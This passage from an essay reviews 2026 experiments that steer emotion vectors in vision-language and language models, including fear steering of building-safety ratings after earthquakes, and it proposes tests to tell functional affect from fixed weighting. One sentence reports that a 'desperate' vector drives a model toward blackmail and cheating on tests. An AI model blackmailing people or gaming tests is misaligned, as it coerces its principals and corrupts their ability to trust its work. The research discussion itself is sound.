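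In an experiment closer to perception, Zhou (2026, *FearCaut-Qwen*) gave a vision-language model photographs of 65 buildings taken after earthquakes. The model wrote a structured description of each building, then rated its safety. Without steering, it identified only 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings, but it never called a safer building unsafe.

Zhou then added a fear vector taken from photographs of emotional scenes. Zhou had removed photographs of damage and disasters from that set so that the vector wouldn't just represent rubble. The model now identified 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings, but it also called 10 of the 28 safer ones unsafe. Subtracting the vector made it call none of them unsafe. A happiness vector increased correct identifications only from 10 to 11, and a random vector of the same size increased them to 12.

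This is mainly a change in criterion, which fell from 1.35 to −0.16, measured from the midpoint between the two kinds of building. Sensitivity also appeared to fall, from 1.52 to 1.03, but that is less certain. The original model made no false alarms, so Zhou had to use a standard correction to calculate its sensitivity. With the same correction, a single false alarm would have lowered the original figure to about 1.03 too.

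Steering the model only while it wrote its descriptions produced 17 of the 18 extra identifications, while steering it only while it rated fixed descriptions produced one. So the fear vector worked mostly by changing how the model described the buildings. This doesn't show that the model saw more damage, because the average severity in its descriptions rose whether Zhou added or subtracted the vector, even though the ratings moved in opposite directions. About half of the descriptions also didn't follow the required format, which makes them hard to compare.

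Zhou's experiment is the clearest case here of altering an emotion representation and measuring reports about what is in an image. It doesn't show improved detection, and it can't separate fear from other negative emotions because Zhou had no usable sadness vector for comparison. Zhou also didn't vary reward, so the experiment can't show whether reward works through fear. The smoke classifier has a similar bias without any emotion representation.

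*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that emotion steering changed whether a model judged an image safe or dangerous, but left its judgements of a person's gender largely the same. This is some evidence that steering doesn't disturb every judgement equally. But steering also changed which emotion the model attributed to the person in the picture, so the model might have inferred danger from a face it judged to be frightened, without attending to the scene any differently.

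Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, measured attention directly, but they compared texts with different emotional tones instead of altering the model's internal state. One Llama model correctly answered 48% of factual questions about neutral passages and 31% of those about angry ones. A classifier identified a passage's emotion from attention patterns alone 86% of the time. But the passages differed in more than tone, so the angry ones may have been harder to read.

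### Telling functional affect from weighting

Functional affect and a fixed weighting can produce the same answers on one task, so telling them apart would require finding a single state that responds to different kinds of trouble and changes several abilities. The "desperate" vector partly meets this standard, since failed tests and a shrinking token budget both activate it, and it affects both blackmail and cheating. The evidence would be stronger if the vector also changed what the model detected.

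Researchers could use paired images, like those used to test whether vision-language models look at the picture, to check whether steering a model toward fear redirects its attention toward threats. One pair might show the same wall with and without a crack, and another the same room with a red or a blue chair. A model that just says "dangerous" more often would get one image in each crack pair wrong. If steering helped the model solve crack pairs and made it worse at chair pairs, the fear state would have redirected its attention.

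Researchers would also need to show that the state concerns the agent's own situation. A vector that is equally active when the model reads about a frightened character may represent fear without making the model afraid, even in the functional sense. Researchers could describe the same danger as a threat to the model or to someone else, and compare the effects on an unrelated task. An affective state's effect on that task should fade when the danger passes, whereas a fixed weighting would stay the same.

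None of these tests would show that reward-driven salience *requires* the affective state, because none of them removes it. To test that, researchers could reward one copy of a model for reporting cracks and another for counting windows, confirm that the copies attend to different things in the same photographs, and then delete the emotion vectors from both. If the difference remained, it didn't depend on those vectors. Zhou silenced 256 units that helped the model recognise fear in photographs, and the number of unsafe buildings it identified changed by only one. But Zhou hadn't trained the model to look for damage, and the units had little to do with the effect of the fear vector.

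Even if every test came back positive, it would remain an open question whether the system feels anything, because the tests measure what a state does, and a system could in principle do the same things without feeling. In people, reports provide further evidence. Thomas mentions blindsight, in which people respond to things they aren't conscious of seeing, and researchers recognise the condition partly because patients report no awareness of those things. A language model's reports are much weaker evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "happy" vector and asked the model how it felt, it said it was quite content. That answer would be expected whether the vector produced a feeling or only made cheerful words more likely.

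Negative results wouldn't settle whether a system has feelings either, since it might have experiences that don't help direct its attention. Someone who assumes that the same functions always bring the same experiences can treat the tests as evidence about feeling. But the tests can't support that assumption, because they would come out the same if it were false.
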